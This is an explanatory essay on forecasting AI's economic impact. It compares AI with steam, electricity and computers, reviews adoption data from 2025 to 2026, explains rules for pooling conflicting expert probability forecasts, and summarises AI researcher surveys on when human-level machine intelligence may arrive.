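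Faster AI research is an earlier sign, but it is easy to overrate, because a laboratory could speed up its own research several times over without changing the growth rate of the world economy. In the assembly-line model, a laboratory whose AI systems do half the steps of research can at most double its speed, and it gains less if the staff can't divide up the remaining steps, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. For economic growth to speed up, the resulting AI must then do enough useful work elsewhere to pay for more AI.

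## What if AI spreads like steam, electricity and computers?

How soon AI does that much useful work depends partly on how quickly firms learn to use it. Some forecasters use general purpose technologies as their reference class. They expect AI to raise growth the way steam, electricity and computers did, decades after the invention and by a modest amount in any one year.

### When the gains arrived

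James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Britain's steam engines did not match its water wheels in total power until 1830. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, worked out how much steam added to yearly growth in British labour productivity. He counted both the gain from workers having more engines and railways to work with and the gain from steam power becoming cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell by £3.90 in 1900 prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved about £38 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

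Crafts compared steam with American figures for information technology, which covers computers, software and telecommunications equipment.

| Technology | Period | Addition to yearly growth in labour productivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Information technology, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
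| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam spread slowly at first because the early engines burned too much coal to compete with water power in most places. A Watt engine needed about 12.5 lb of coal to do what a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with 5 lb, and high pressure was not economical in textile mills until engineers built better boilers in the 1840s. Railways had an effect sooner, supplying about two-thirds of steam's peak contribution within forty years of the first major line. Crafts's working paper gives a lag of about 80 years between Watt's engine and that peak, and the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), gives about a hundred. Both figures fit a peak between 1850 and 1870.

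Electric motors spread faster. They supplied only about 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories around 1900, nearly twenty years after Edison's first central power stations opened. They took roughly two more decades to reach 50% (David 1990), and by 1929 their share was about 78% (Devine 1983).

| Technology | Starting point | Wide use | Fastest gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Equal to water power in 1830 | 1850–1870 |
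| Electricity, US | Central power stations, 1881 | Half of factory drive around 1920 | 1915–1924 |
| Computers, US | Microprocessor, 1970 | Share of business equipment levels off in the late 1980s | 1995–2004 |

Electricity's effect on growth is hard to separate from that of the petrol engine, which spread in the same years, so *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) treats them together. American labour productivity grew slowly for about 25 years from 1890, sped up between 1915 and 1924, slowed until 1932, and then grew by 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. So the gains from a single group of technologies can come in more than one wave.

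Crafts's figures imply that steam raised British output per worker by a total of about 23% over 150 years, and that information technology raised American output per hour by about 30% in under 30 years. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which by Crafts's rough estimate adds nearly 0.2 percentage points a year to the computer figures. Without this adjustment, the two totals would be about equal, but the gain from computers would still have taken a fifth of the time.

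Neither total includes indirect effects, such as factories moving closer together because of better engines. The totals also don't measure how much slower growth would have been without the technology, since people would have invested in something else. But they give a forecaster a sense of scale. Even if all of the 1.8 points from computers had come on top of 2% growth, the economy would have grown by less than 4% a year. A forecaster who relies on this reference class alone should give explosive growth almost no chance.

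Steam, electricity and computers are also all successes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that nuclear power never became too cheap to meter and that passenger jets no longer fly at supersonic speeds. A forecaster who compares AI with electricity assumes that AI will not disappoint in the same way.

### Why the gains came late

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two main reasons for the delay. People need time to build enough of the new equipment to affect a whole economy, and time to discover and make the other changes that let them use it well.

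David, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, blamed the slow spread of electric motors in factories on the cost of replacing plants that still worked. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work.

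Computers required similar changes. Firms that install large planning systems usually spend several times as much on training and redesigning their work as on the hardware and software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a finding that the benefits of a firm's computer investments grew for about seven years before peaking. Whole industries take longer to change. Online shopping made up 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999 and was only approaching 10% almost two decades later, because sellers had to build warehouses and delivery networks and customers had to change their habits.

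Reorganisation can also make productivity growth look too low at first and too high later. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 1,000 chairs a month. It moves ten of them to redesigning the workshop, and output falls to 900. Statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not the new design, so measured productivity falls by 10%. When the ten go back to making chairs, the firm makes 1,200 a month. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, although the firm is only a fifth more productive than at the start.

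If many firms do this at once, national figures understate productivity growth while firms are building up such assets quickly, and overstate it later. Slow growth is therefore weak evidence for or against a new technology, because it can occur both while firms are building these assets and when the technology disappoints. Recent trends are also of little help, because in American data since 1948, labour productivity growth in one decade explains less than 1% of the variation in growth in the next.

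### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for expecting AI to follow this pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades". In their account, researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws change. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, stresses that each stage feeds back into the others, so progress in AI itself depends partly on experience with real uses.

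Different obstacles limit the speed of each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of delay are obvious. Better models do not remove that sort of obstacle, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving fast. They also told readers not to treat the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 as support for their view.

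This is consistent, but it means that almost no news about AI's abilities can count as evidence for or against their view. In a footnote, they concede one main exception, which is AI that improves itself. They think obstacles outside the laboratory would still slow it down, but they say they are more likely to be wrong if researchers achieve it. *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to the same possibility. People who expect sudden change imagine AI advancing in relative isolation inside a laboratory, where slow customers and old regulations matter much less.

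*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. The agricultural revolution supports this objection, because farming took thousands of years to spread and Karnofsky still uses it as one of his two standards. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect transformative AI later, but it is weak evidence of how large the eventual change will be.

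### Acemoglu's arithmetic

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect over ten years by multiplying the share of work it would change by the average saving on that work. Studies available at the time suggested that AI could affect about 20% of work, and that using it would be profitable within a decade for about 23% of that. This gives 4.6% of all work. Early experiments had found savings that averaged 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs. The gain is then:

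0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu first estimated that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over ten years. He then lowered the ten-year total to below 0.53% because the experiments he relied on had mostly tested easy tasks, and he expected AI to help less with hard ones.

The multiplication is reasonable for small changes, so the dispute is mainly about the inputs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did a similar calculation for just two kinds of job. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, 120 million private-sector workers could produce what 122 million did before, a gain of 1.7%. Replacing 60% of the 2.2 million people in call centres would add about 1%. Over ten years, the two changes would add roughly 0.27 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, about four times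 Acemoglu's figure for the whole economy. The comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because they left out the cost of the machines and did not claim that the changes would happen in any particular decade.

Acemoglu's inputs also describe the AI of 2023 and early 2024. If AI instead affected 40% of work and cut the total cost of that work by 30%, productivity would rise by 12% in ten years, or about 1.1% a year. That would be large by historical standards, though far below explosive growth. No plausible inputs would produce explosive growth, because the formula counts only savings on work that people already do. It leaves out any gains from discoveries AI might make, so it cannot show that those gains will be small.

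### The 3% ceiling

*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, starts from a simpler base rate. Electricity, modern medicine and computers all changed the world, yet trend growth in GDP per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. Anyone who expects AI to push growth much higher therefore needs strong evidence.

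The Gradient essay attributes the ceiling to the kind of bottleneck Clancy described in research, but across whole industries. An economy might divide its workers equally between writing articles and putting up buildings, for consumers who want both in fixed proportions. If AI made writing a hundred times faster, nearly all the writers could become builders, but total output would only about double. The real economy has followed a milder version of this pattern. Televisions and food have become cheaper to make, while health care and education, which still need many workers, take up a growing share of spending. The essay adds that rules and politics often keep available technology out of use. London Underground drivers, for example, earn close to twice the national median, although machines that could partly or wholly replace them have existed for decades.

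Some of the essay's technical objections look weaker now. It cited warnings that a further tenfold increase in computing would be impractical, and treated it as significant that OpenAI did not plan to train GPT-5 for some time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The essay's economic argument does not depend on those predictions, and better chatbots do not by themselves speed up construction or nursing.

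The ceiling is less certain than it looks. By the same reasoning, a forecaster in 1750 could have set a much lower ceiling, which British growth would have exceeded by 1860. The Gradient accepts that growth has accelerated before and could do so again if AI automated the whole process of innovation. So the 3% figure is a good guide to the effect of another invention like the computer, but it doesn't show whether AI is one.

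### Spreading through existing networks

Steam and electricity needed engines, power stations and rebuilt factories. AI can spread through the computers and internet connections that most office workers already have, so a company can offer them a new model on the day it is ready. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and the major AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew more than tenfold in two years.

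Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", and that what matters is how often people use AI and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. A majority of American doctors reported using AI, but only about 12% used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. They also argue that many of ChatGPT's first 100 million users were curious people trying something famous, and that it took roughly another year to reach 200 million.

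Instant access removes much of the first delay, the time needed to put new equipment in front of users, but the second delay remains. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. The lag could be far shorter than the 40 years for electricity if AI follows the computer investments that took about seven years to pay off fully within a firm, but it could still be about 20 years if AI follows online shopping. The revenue figures are stronger evidence against the sceptics than the user counts, because people seldom keep paying out of curiosity alone.

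### What firms and workers were doing by 2026

Surveys of AI use give very different answers depending on whom they ask.

| Measure, United States | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in at least one business function | November 2025–January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
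| Labour force employed at firms that have adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Individuals using generative AI at work or at home | May 2026 | 62% |

The first two figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a Census Bureau survey. San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* reports the next two, and attributes the differences mainly to whom each survey samples and whether it counts firms or people. The 78% comes from a survey of senior leaders. The last is from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

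In the Census survey, firms expected their rate of AI use to reach 22% within six months, and it was at about that level by July 2026. If it keeps rising at that pace, half of American firms will use AI by about 2031, some eight years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took about 40 years to provide half the power that drove factory machinery, but the two measures are not equivalent, because a firm counts as an AI user even if it applies AI to only one function. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer functions. Firms' reported use may also understate actual use, since workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function.

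The share of working hours in which people use AI is a closer equivalent to the share of factory drive. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They take this as a sign of slow diffusion. But ChatGPT was less than two years old at the time, and electric motors took nearly twenty years to reach 5% of factory drive. By this comparison, AI spread much faster at first. The difference is smaller if we count from earlier forms of AI, which firms had been using for years.

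The essay also converts those hours into a gain in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saved a quarter of the time in each hour of use. This gain is a one-off, so to raise yearly growth by 0.7 points at the same rate of saving, people would have to use AI for an extra 2.8% of all work hours every year. That would be fast but possible, and Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) found that use was still growing rapidly in December 2025.

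A large gain on one task can produce only a small gain in final output. Suppose writing code is a third of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes it three times as fast. A software firm can then release only about 29% more programs, because deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it still take as long as before. The firm might do better after reorganising those other steps, but extra programs are worth little if nobody wants them.

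Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of gains across the whole economy as "early and mixed", although researchers can measure gains within narrow tasks. American labour productivity growth has risen from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, though perhaps not because of AI. The acceleration that came with computers was slightly larger, from 1.54% a year in 1991–95 to 2.43% in 1996–2001, and began about 26 years after the microprocessor. If AI caused even half of the recent rise, its gains arrived much sooner than the history of steam, electricity and computers would suggest, though their size is fairly typical of those technologies.

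## How can conflicting expert forecasts be combined?

Informed people can give very different probabilities for the same event. For example, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of explosive growth if AI could do most or all human tasks, while Clancy gave 10% to 20%. Someone who respects both forecasters and has to set a budget may want a single number. Pooling uses a formula to combine several people's probabilities into one, and different formulas can give very different results.

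### Five rules applied to three forecasts

Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 5%, 20% and 80%.

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, or linear pooling | Add the forecasts and divide by three | 35% |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the odds and take the cube root | 27% |
| Extremized geometric mean | Do the same, then raise the result to the power 1.5 | 19% |
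| Multiplicative pooling | Multiply the odds and take no root | 5% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A forecast of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the three forecasts of 5%, 20% and 80% have odds of 0.053, 0.25 and 4. Their product is 0.053, and the cube root of that, 0.375, gives the combined odds. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, which here is 0.375/1.375, or 27%. Statisticians often call this method averaging the log odds, which gives the same answer.

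Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast further from 50%. Raising the pooled odds of 0.375 to the power 1.5 gives odds of 0.229, which lowers the forecast from 27% to 19%. If the pooled forecast had been above 50%, the same step would have raised it. In multiplicative pooling, the odds of 0.25 and 4 multiply to 1, so the result is the most sceptical expert's forecast of 5%.

The rules also differ in how much one extreme forecast can move the result. If the sceptic says 0.01% instead of 5%, the mean falls only from 35% to 33% and the median stays at 20%, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 27% to 4%.

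Whether that drop is good depends on why the sceptic is so sure. A commenter on the forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, so the mean is about 1 in 100, which is absurd. Another commenter replied with an example in which ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the Covid virus, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both examples, so you can't tell from them alone whether to trust the outlier.

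### Shared and private information

The right rule for combining forecasts depends partly on whether the experts have seen the same evidence. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), a review of the main rules, uses the example of a panel of climate experts who all give an event a 90% chance. If they have read the same data and interpret it in the same way, the panel's forecast should also be 90%. But if each began with a much lower figure and raised it because of evidence the others haven't seen, the panel has more evidence than any one member, and its forecast should be above 90%. Dietrich and List favour geometric pooling for shared evidence and multiplicative pooling for private evidence.

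Multiplicative pooling starts from the probability that the experts would all have given before they saw their private evidence. The 5% in the table is based on a starting probability of 50%. Suppose it was 10% instead, which is odds of 1/9. An expert who now says 20% has found evidence that multiplies those odds by 2.25. The one who says 80% has found evidence that multiplies them by 36, and the one who says 5% has found evidence that roughly halves them. Together, the evidence multiplies the odds by about 38, raising them from 1/9 to about 4.3, which is a probability of 81%.

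So the same three forecasts can combine to either 5% or 81%, depending on a starting point that AI experts rarely state and may not share. Davidson's trial-counting estimate could serve as that starting point, but only for experts who had started from it. Multiplicative pooling is unusable for AI forecasts without an agreed starting point.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using the mean when one expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and nobody knows which expert is which. Each of the three experts then has a one in three chance of being the right guide, so the combined forecast is 35%. This assumption fits forecasts from models that contradict each other better than forecasts from people who have each weighed all the arguments.

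Extremizing, which means moving an averaged forecast further from 50%, is a compromise for experts whose evidence partly overlaps. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why averages tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that probabilities can't go above 100%, so an expert who ought to say 99% can err upwards by one point but downwards by many, and such errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median and the mean of log odds largely avoid this problem. The other reason applies to every kind of average. Experts know they are missing information, so they sensibly give less extreme forecasts, but the group as a whole is missing less than any one of them.

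However, 50% may be the wrong point to push the average away from. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) instead moves the average away from what people would have believed without the experts. In the paper's example, American growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1% for next year. The average prediction is 1.3%, which is 1.7 points below that norm. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 widens the gap to 2.5 points, giving a forecast of 0.5%.

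The same idea can reverse the adjustment for AGI. Pushing the pooled 27% away from 50% lowers it to 19%, but pushing it away from a starting point of 10% by the same power raises it to 41%, because 27% is then a sign that the experts have found evidence in favour. Neyman and Roughgarden proved their results for averages of quantities such as growth rates, so applying them to odds goes beyond what they proved.

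They also judged each method by its worst case. With seven experts, trusting one at random guarantees 14% of the improvement that someone with all the experts' evidence could make. Averaging guarantees about 25%, and extremizing away from a known starting point about 31%. These guarantees require each additional expert to add less than the last, which isn't always true. Suppose two people each toss a coin in secret, and a prize depends on whether the coins match. Each knows only their own coin and so puts the chance of the prize at 50%, but together they have enough information to know the result. An expert on algorithms and an expert on chip supply could be in a similar position, and they would learn more by talking than by having their forecasts averaged.

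### What each rule keeps and loses

Mathematicians compare the rules by listing properties that a good one might have. No rule has all of them.

| Rule | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Chances of exclusive outcomes add up to 100% | The order of pooling and learning makes a difference |
| Median | If all agree, their forecast stands | Chances may not add up to 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Pooling before or after shared news gives the same answer | The answer can depend on how people divide up the outcomes |
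| Extremized geometric mean | Makes some use of private evidence | If all say 20%, the pooled forecast is 11% |
| Multiplicative pooling | It makes no difference whether one expert learns something before pooling or the group learns it afterwards | If all agree, the pooled forecast may still differ |

Suppose the three experts read a result that they all consider three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2050 as if it isn't. Each expert triples their odds, and their forecasts become 14%, 43% and 92%, with a mean of 50%. But averaging the original forecasts first, to get 35%, and then tripling the odds gives 62%. With the geometric mean, the result is 53% in either order. Dietrich and List point out that if the order affects the result, people can influence the group's forecast by choosing when to release information.

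Taking the geometric mean of experts' odds for each outcome separately can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes: AGI before 2050, AGI between 2050 and 2100, and AGI later or never. Each expert gives a different outcome a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. Pooling the odds separately gives each outcome a 32.5% chance, for a total of only 97.5%. The medians add up to 75%. Dietrich and List's version pools all the outcomes together and rescales the results to total 100%, so each gets a third. *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the chance of AGI before 2050 then rises just because someone also asked about the later periods. The objection is correct, but the rise here is less than one percentage point, far smaller than the differences between the pooling rules' forecasts.

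The mean avoids this because the pooled chance of an outcome depends only on the experts' forecasts of that outcome. If there are more than two possible outcomes, weighted and unweighted means are the only rules that have this property and also leave a forecast unchanged when all the experts agree on it. Dietrich and List conclude that the mean can be defended as a fair procedure but not as the best use of evidence. An organisation that reports what experts in a field think could therefore reasonably publish the mean, but an investor who wants the most accurate forecast should consider the other rules.

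### Results on questions with known answers

Most of the evidence on pooling comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events for tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. A typical question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. Researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

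Baron and colleagues looked for the power that would have worked best on 80 of these questions. They divided the forecasters by self-rated expertise.

| Forecasters and rule | Best power | Score without extremizing | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

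Extremizing cut the error of the mean forecast by 21% for the more expert group and 29% for the others. These gains are somewhat overstated because Baron and colleagues chose how much to extremize after they knew the answers. The more expert group needed less extremizing, presumably because its members were missing less information.

Other tests found similar results. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, first corrected each person's forecasts for habitual overconfidence or underconfidence and then averaged the log odds. Their method scored 26.7% better than simple averaging and did better on 86% of the individual problems. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, also beat several common rules, using forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts. Extremizing can still make a forecast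 worse. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves only that, within its own model, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to harm.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) examines why pooling works. Taking the mean of untrained people's forecasts, made a month ahead, cancelled out random errors, which improved the score by about 0.07. It also pulled forecasts towards 50% and discarded private information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, so the net gain was about 0.05. Averaging on a stretched scale similar to log odds removed most of the 0.02 loss. A more elaborate method, which is designed to separate private information from error and usually extremizes, did better still.

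That more elaborate method lost its advantage when the forecasters belonged to the same team. Teammates had already shared what they knew, so most of their remaining disagreement was error, and the method treated some of that error as private information. AI researchers who read the same papers and discuss them online are probably more like teammates than strangers. Employees of AI companies are an exception, since they may have seen unpublished results.

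All the questions in the 2022 analysis were open for 180 days or less, so they are a weak guide to forecasts about 2050. Nobody can fit an extremizing power to forecasts of transformative AI, because none has yet come true or failed in a way that everyone accepts. The powers that Baron and colleagues found for the mean would lower the 35% mean for AGI to 18% or 13%, a large change to base on questions about elections and treaties. It is safer to report both the mean and the geometric mean of odds, without extremizing either. If a decision depends on the difference between 27% and 35%, the forecasts are probably too weak to support that decision.

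### Averaging dates

People combining forecasts of when something will happen also have to choose whether to average the probabilities or the years. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2040, while another gives it a 10% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2100.

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert | 50% | 90% | At least 90% |
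| Late expert | At most 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean of the two | 25–30% | 50% | 70–75% |

Averaging the two experts' probabilities gives a pooled median of 2040, the year the mean reaches 50%. The geometric mean of odds gives the same year, because the experts' odds for 2040 are 9 and 1/9, which multiply to one. Averaging the experts' own medians, 2030 and 2100, gives 2065, which is 25 years later than the other two methods give for the same forecasts.

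Averaging the experts' median years ignores how confident each expert is. Suppose the late expert keeps the 10% chance by 2040 but moves the median from 2100 to 2300. The average of the medians jumps by a century to 2165, although the experts' views of the next few decades haven't changed. The pooled median stays at 2040. Averaging also fails when an expert thinks AGI will probably never arrive, because that expert has no median year, or when a median has no specific year. Davidson's model puts the median somewhere after 2100, which can't be averaged with Cotra's 2052.

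Averaging dates makes sense when forecasters differ only by small errors. If two engineers expect a bridge to open in March and in May, each give or take a month, April is a good forecast. For AGI, where people disagree about how the world works, averaging the probabilities for several fixed years and publishing the whole curve is better. A pooled median of 2040 would not show that at least a quarter of the probability falls before 2030 and at least another quarter after 2100.

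### Weighting by past performance

All these calculations give the experts equal weight. If the experts who said 5%, 20% and 80% instead receive weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the mean is 17%. Reversing the weights gives 55%. That gap is larger than the gap between the mean and the geometric mean, so forecasters have reason to ask which experts deserve more weight.

The best-known formal method is Roger Cooke's classical model. Before giving their forecasts, experts answer calibration questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers but they don't. For each question they give a range, often with a 5% chance that the true value lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above, so a well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss about one true value in ten. The model gives little or no weight to experts who miss far more often. Among well-calibrated experts, it gives more weight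 to those with narrower ranges, because a very wide range is seldom wrong but provides little information.

Analysts usually test the classical model by weighting experts on their answers to some of the calibration questions and checking how well those weights perform on the rest, because the outcomes they most want to forecast may be years away. This shows whether skill carries over from one calibration question to another, but not whether it carries over to a forecast decades ahead.

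For AI, an analyst could ask experts to forecast next year's benchmark scores, the price of computing or the share of firms using AI. The answers would help identify experts who are generally overconfident. They would give little evidence about who is right about 2050, because someone who expects bottlenecks to hold back growth and someone who expects explosive growth could make identical forecasts for next year.

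Satopää and colleagues describe a simpler scheme that weights people by their past Brier scores and by how often they update their forecasts. Anyone without a record gets the accuracy rating of a person who always says 50%. If nobody has a record on the relevant kind of question, everyone gets the same accuracy weight. The update weights would still differ between people, but they reward effort, and people who update often may just be reacting to every news story.

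### Discussion before pooling

Experts can also exchange reasons before anyone pools their forecasts. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question privately and a coordinator sends them an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons. They then revise their forecasts, usually over several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, experts are less swayed by each other's reputations and can more easily change their minds without embarrassment.

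The Good Judgment Project tested a less formal kind of discussion. It randomly assigned some people to teams whose members could debate each other's predictions but still gave separate forecasts. Team members were more accurate on average than people who worked alone. Satopää and colleagues warn that teams can also spread conformity, which increases shared errors, and they expect this danger to be greater in badly run teams.

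Even before any forecast has been resolved, discussion can correct factual mistakes, bring out evidence that only some experts had, and show that they have understood the question differently. But when forecasts converge, a reader can't tell whether the experts have persuaded each other or grown tired of arguing. Organisers of a Delphi study on AI should therefore publish both the first-round and final forecasts, along with the experts' reasons for changing their forecasts.

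### When an average misleads

Forecasts should not be combined when they concern different events. The two economists who dated transformative AI to 2032 and 2052 had different events in mind, so the average of their forecasts is 2042, a year in which neither expects anything special to happen. The two events should be treated as separate questions, each with its own forecast.

Combining forecasts also requires checking whether they rely on the same source. Suppose three people each say 80%. If each started from 50% and found separate evidence, multiplying their odds gives 98%. If all three read the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 80%. A simple average can also give too much weight to a popular source. If nine people repeat a report's figure of 20% and one person working independently says 60%, the mean is 24%, but counting the report once gives 40%. Pollsters can't detect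 shared sources from the forecasts alone, so they should ask people what they relied on. Forecasts of transformative AI are especially prone to this problem because many of them cite the same few models.

Forecasts are hardest to combine when a field is divided into two camps. A mean of 50% could come from experts who all say about 50%, or from half who say 95% and half who say 5%. Someone who trusts the camps equally and has to place a single bet can use 50% in both cases. But a divided field calls for different preparation, because one decisive piece of evidence could move the right forecast to near 0% or near 100%. In that case, a government should favour plans that it can quickly expand or abandon.

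The simplest way to handle conflicting forecasts is to report their spread. A chart of all the forecasts shows whether there are camps, and a sentence such as "most answers were below 10% or above 70%" is almost as informative. Some philosophers go further and represent the group's opinion as a set of probabilities instead of one number, an approach that *Opinion Pooling* surveys alongside the usual formulas. A range of 5% to 80% reflects the disagreement accurately but gives little help to someone who has to decide today.

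Splitting the question into steps can show where forecasters disagree, but the combined forecast then depends on whether their probabilities are averaged before or after the steps are multiplied. Suppose explosive growth requires capable AI and then fast adoption. An optimist gives each step 90%, so 81% for both, and a sceptic gives each 10%, so 1% for both. The mean of their final answers is 41%, but averaging each step first gives 50% for each and 25% for both. The 41% is right if one of the two forecasters is reliable and we don't know which. In that case, the arrival of capable AI would make the optimist much more credible, so the chance of fast adoption should then rise above 50%, but averaging each step separately keeps it at 50%.

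An even better approach is to find a claim that explains most of the disagreement and will be settled soon. Suppose two experts agree that AGI by 2050 has an 80% chance if AI systems can run month-long research projects unaided by 2030, and a 20% chance if they can't. One expert gives AI systems a 90% chance of reaching that milestone and the other gives them 10%, so their forecasts for AGI are 74% and 26%, with a mean of 50%. In 2030 the experts will move together to either 80% or 20%, and until then they would do better to argue about month-long research projects than about AGI.

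## What do expert surveys say, and how much depends on the wording?

Much of what people call expert opinion on AI comes from surveys. These surveys go back at least to 1972, when the computer scientist Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most respondents thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, and by most definitions they were right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list several later surveys that asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing.

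| Survey | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | 170 people, over 40% of them from AGI groups | 2040 |
| Walsh, published 2018 | 200 authors at AI conferences | 2065 |
| | 101 robotics authors and engineering fellows | 2061 |
| | 548 readers of an article about a poker-playing program | 2039 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors at machine learning conferences | 2061 |

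Walsh asked three groups the same question, and the dates they gave differed by up to 26 years. The non-experts, who had just been reading about a machine that beat professional poker players, gave the earliest date.

In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' own 2018 survey, which 164 people completed, the median answers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do half of all paid tasks within 10 years, 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50. Raising the share from 90% to 99% therefore doubled the wait. Asking about one broadly capable system instead of a collection of specialised ones raised the median for 90% of tasks from 25 years to 32.5, but the median for 99% stayed at 50.

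They also asked what share of tasks AI could do at the time and would be able to do in five and ten years. The medians were 21.5%, 40% and 60%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, although the first question required no forecast.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, with almost identical questions. It defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, a stricter definition than the one based on most professions. A second question asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

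*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the third. The fourth, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. The dates below for the fourth survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

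| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

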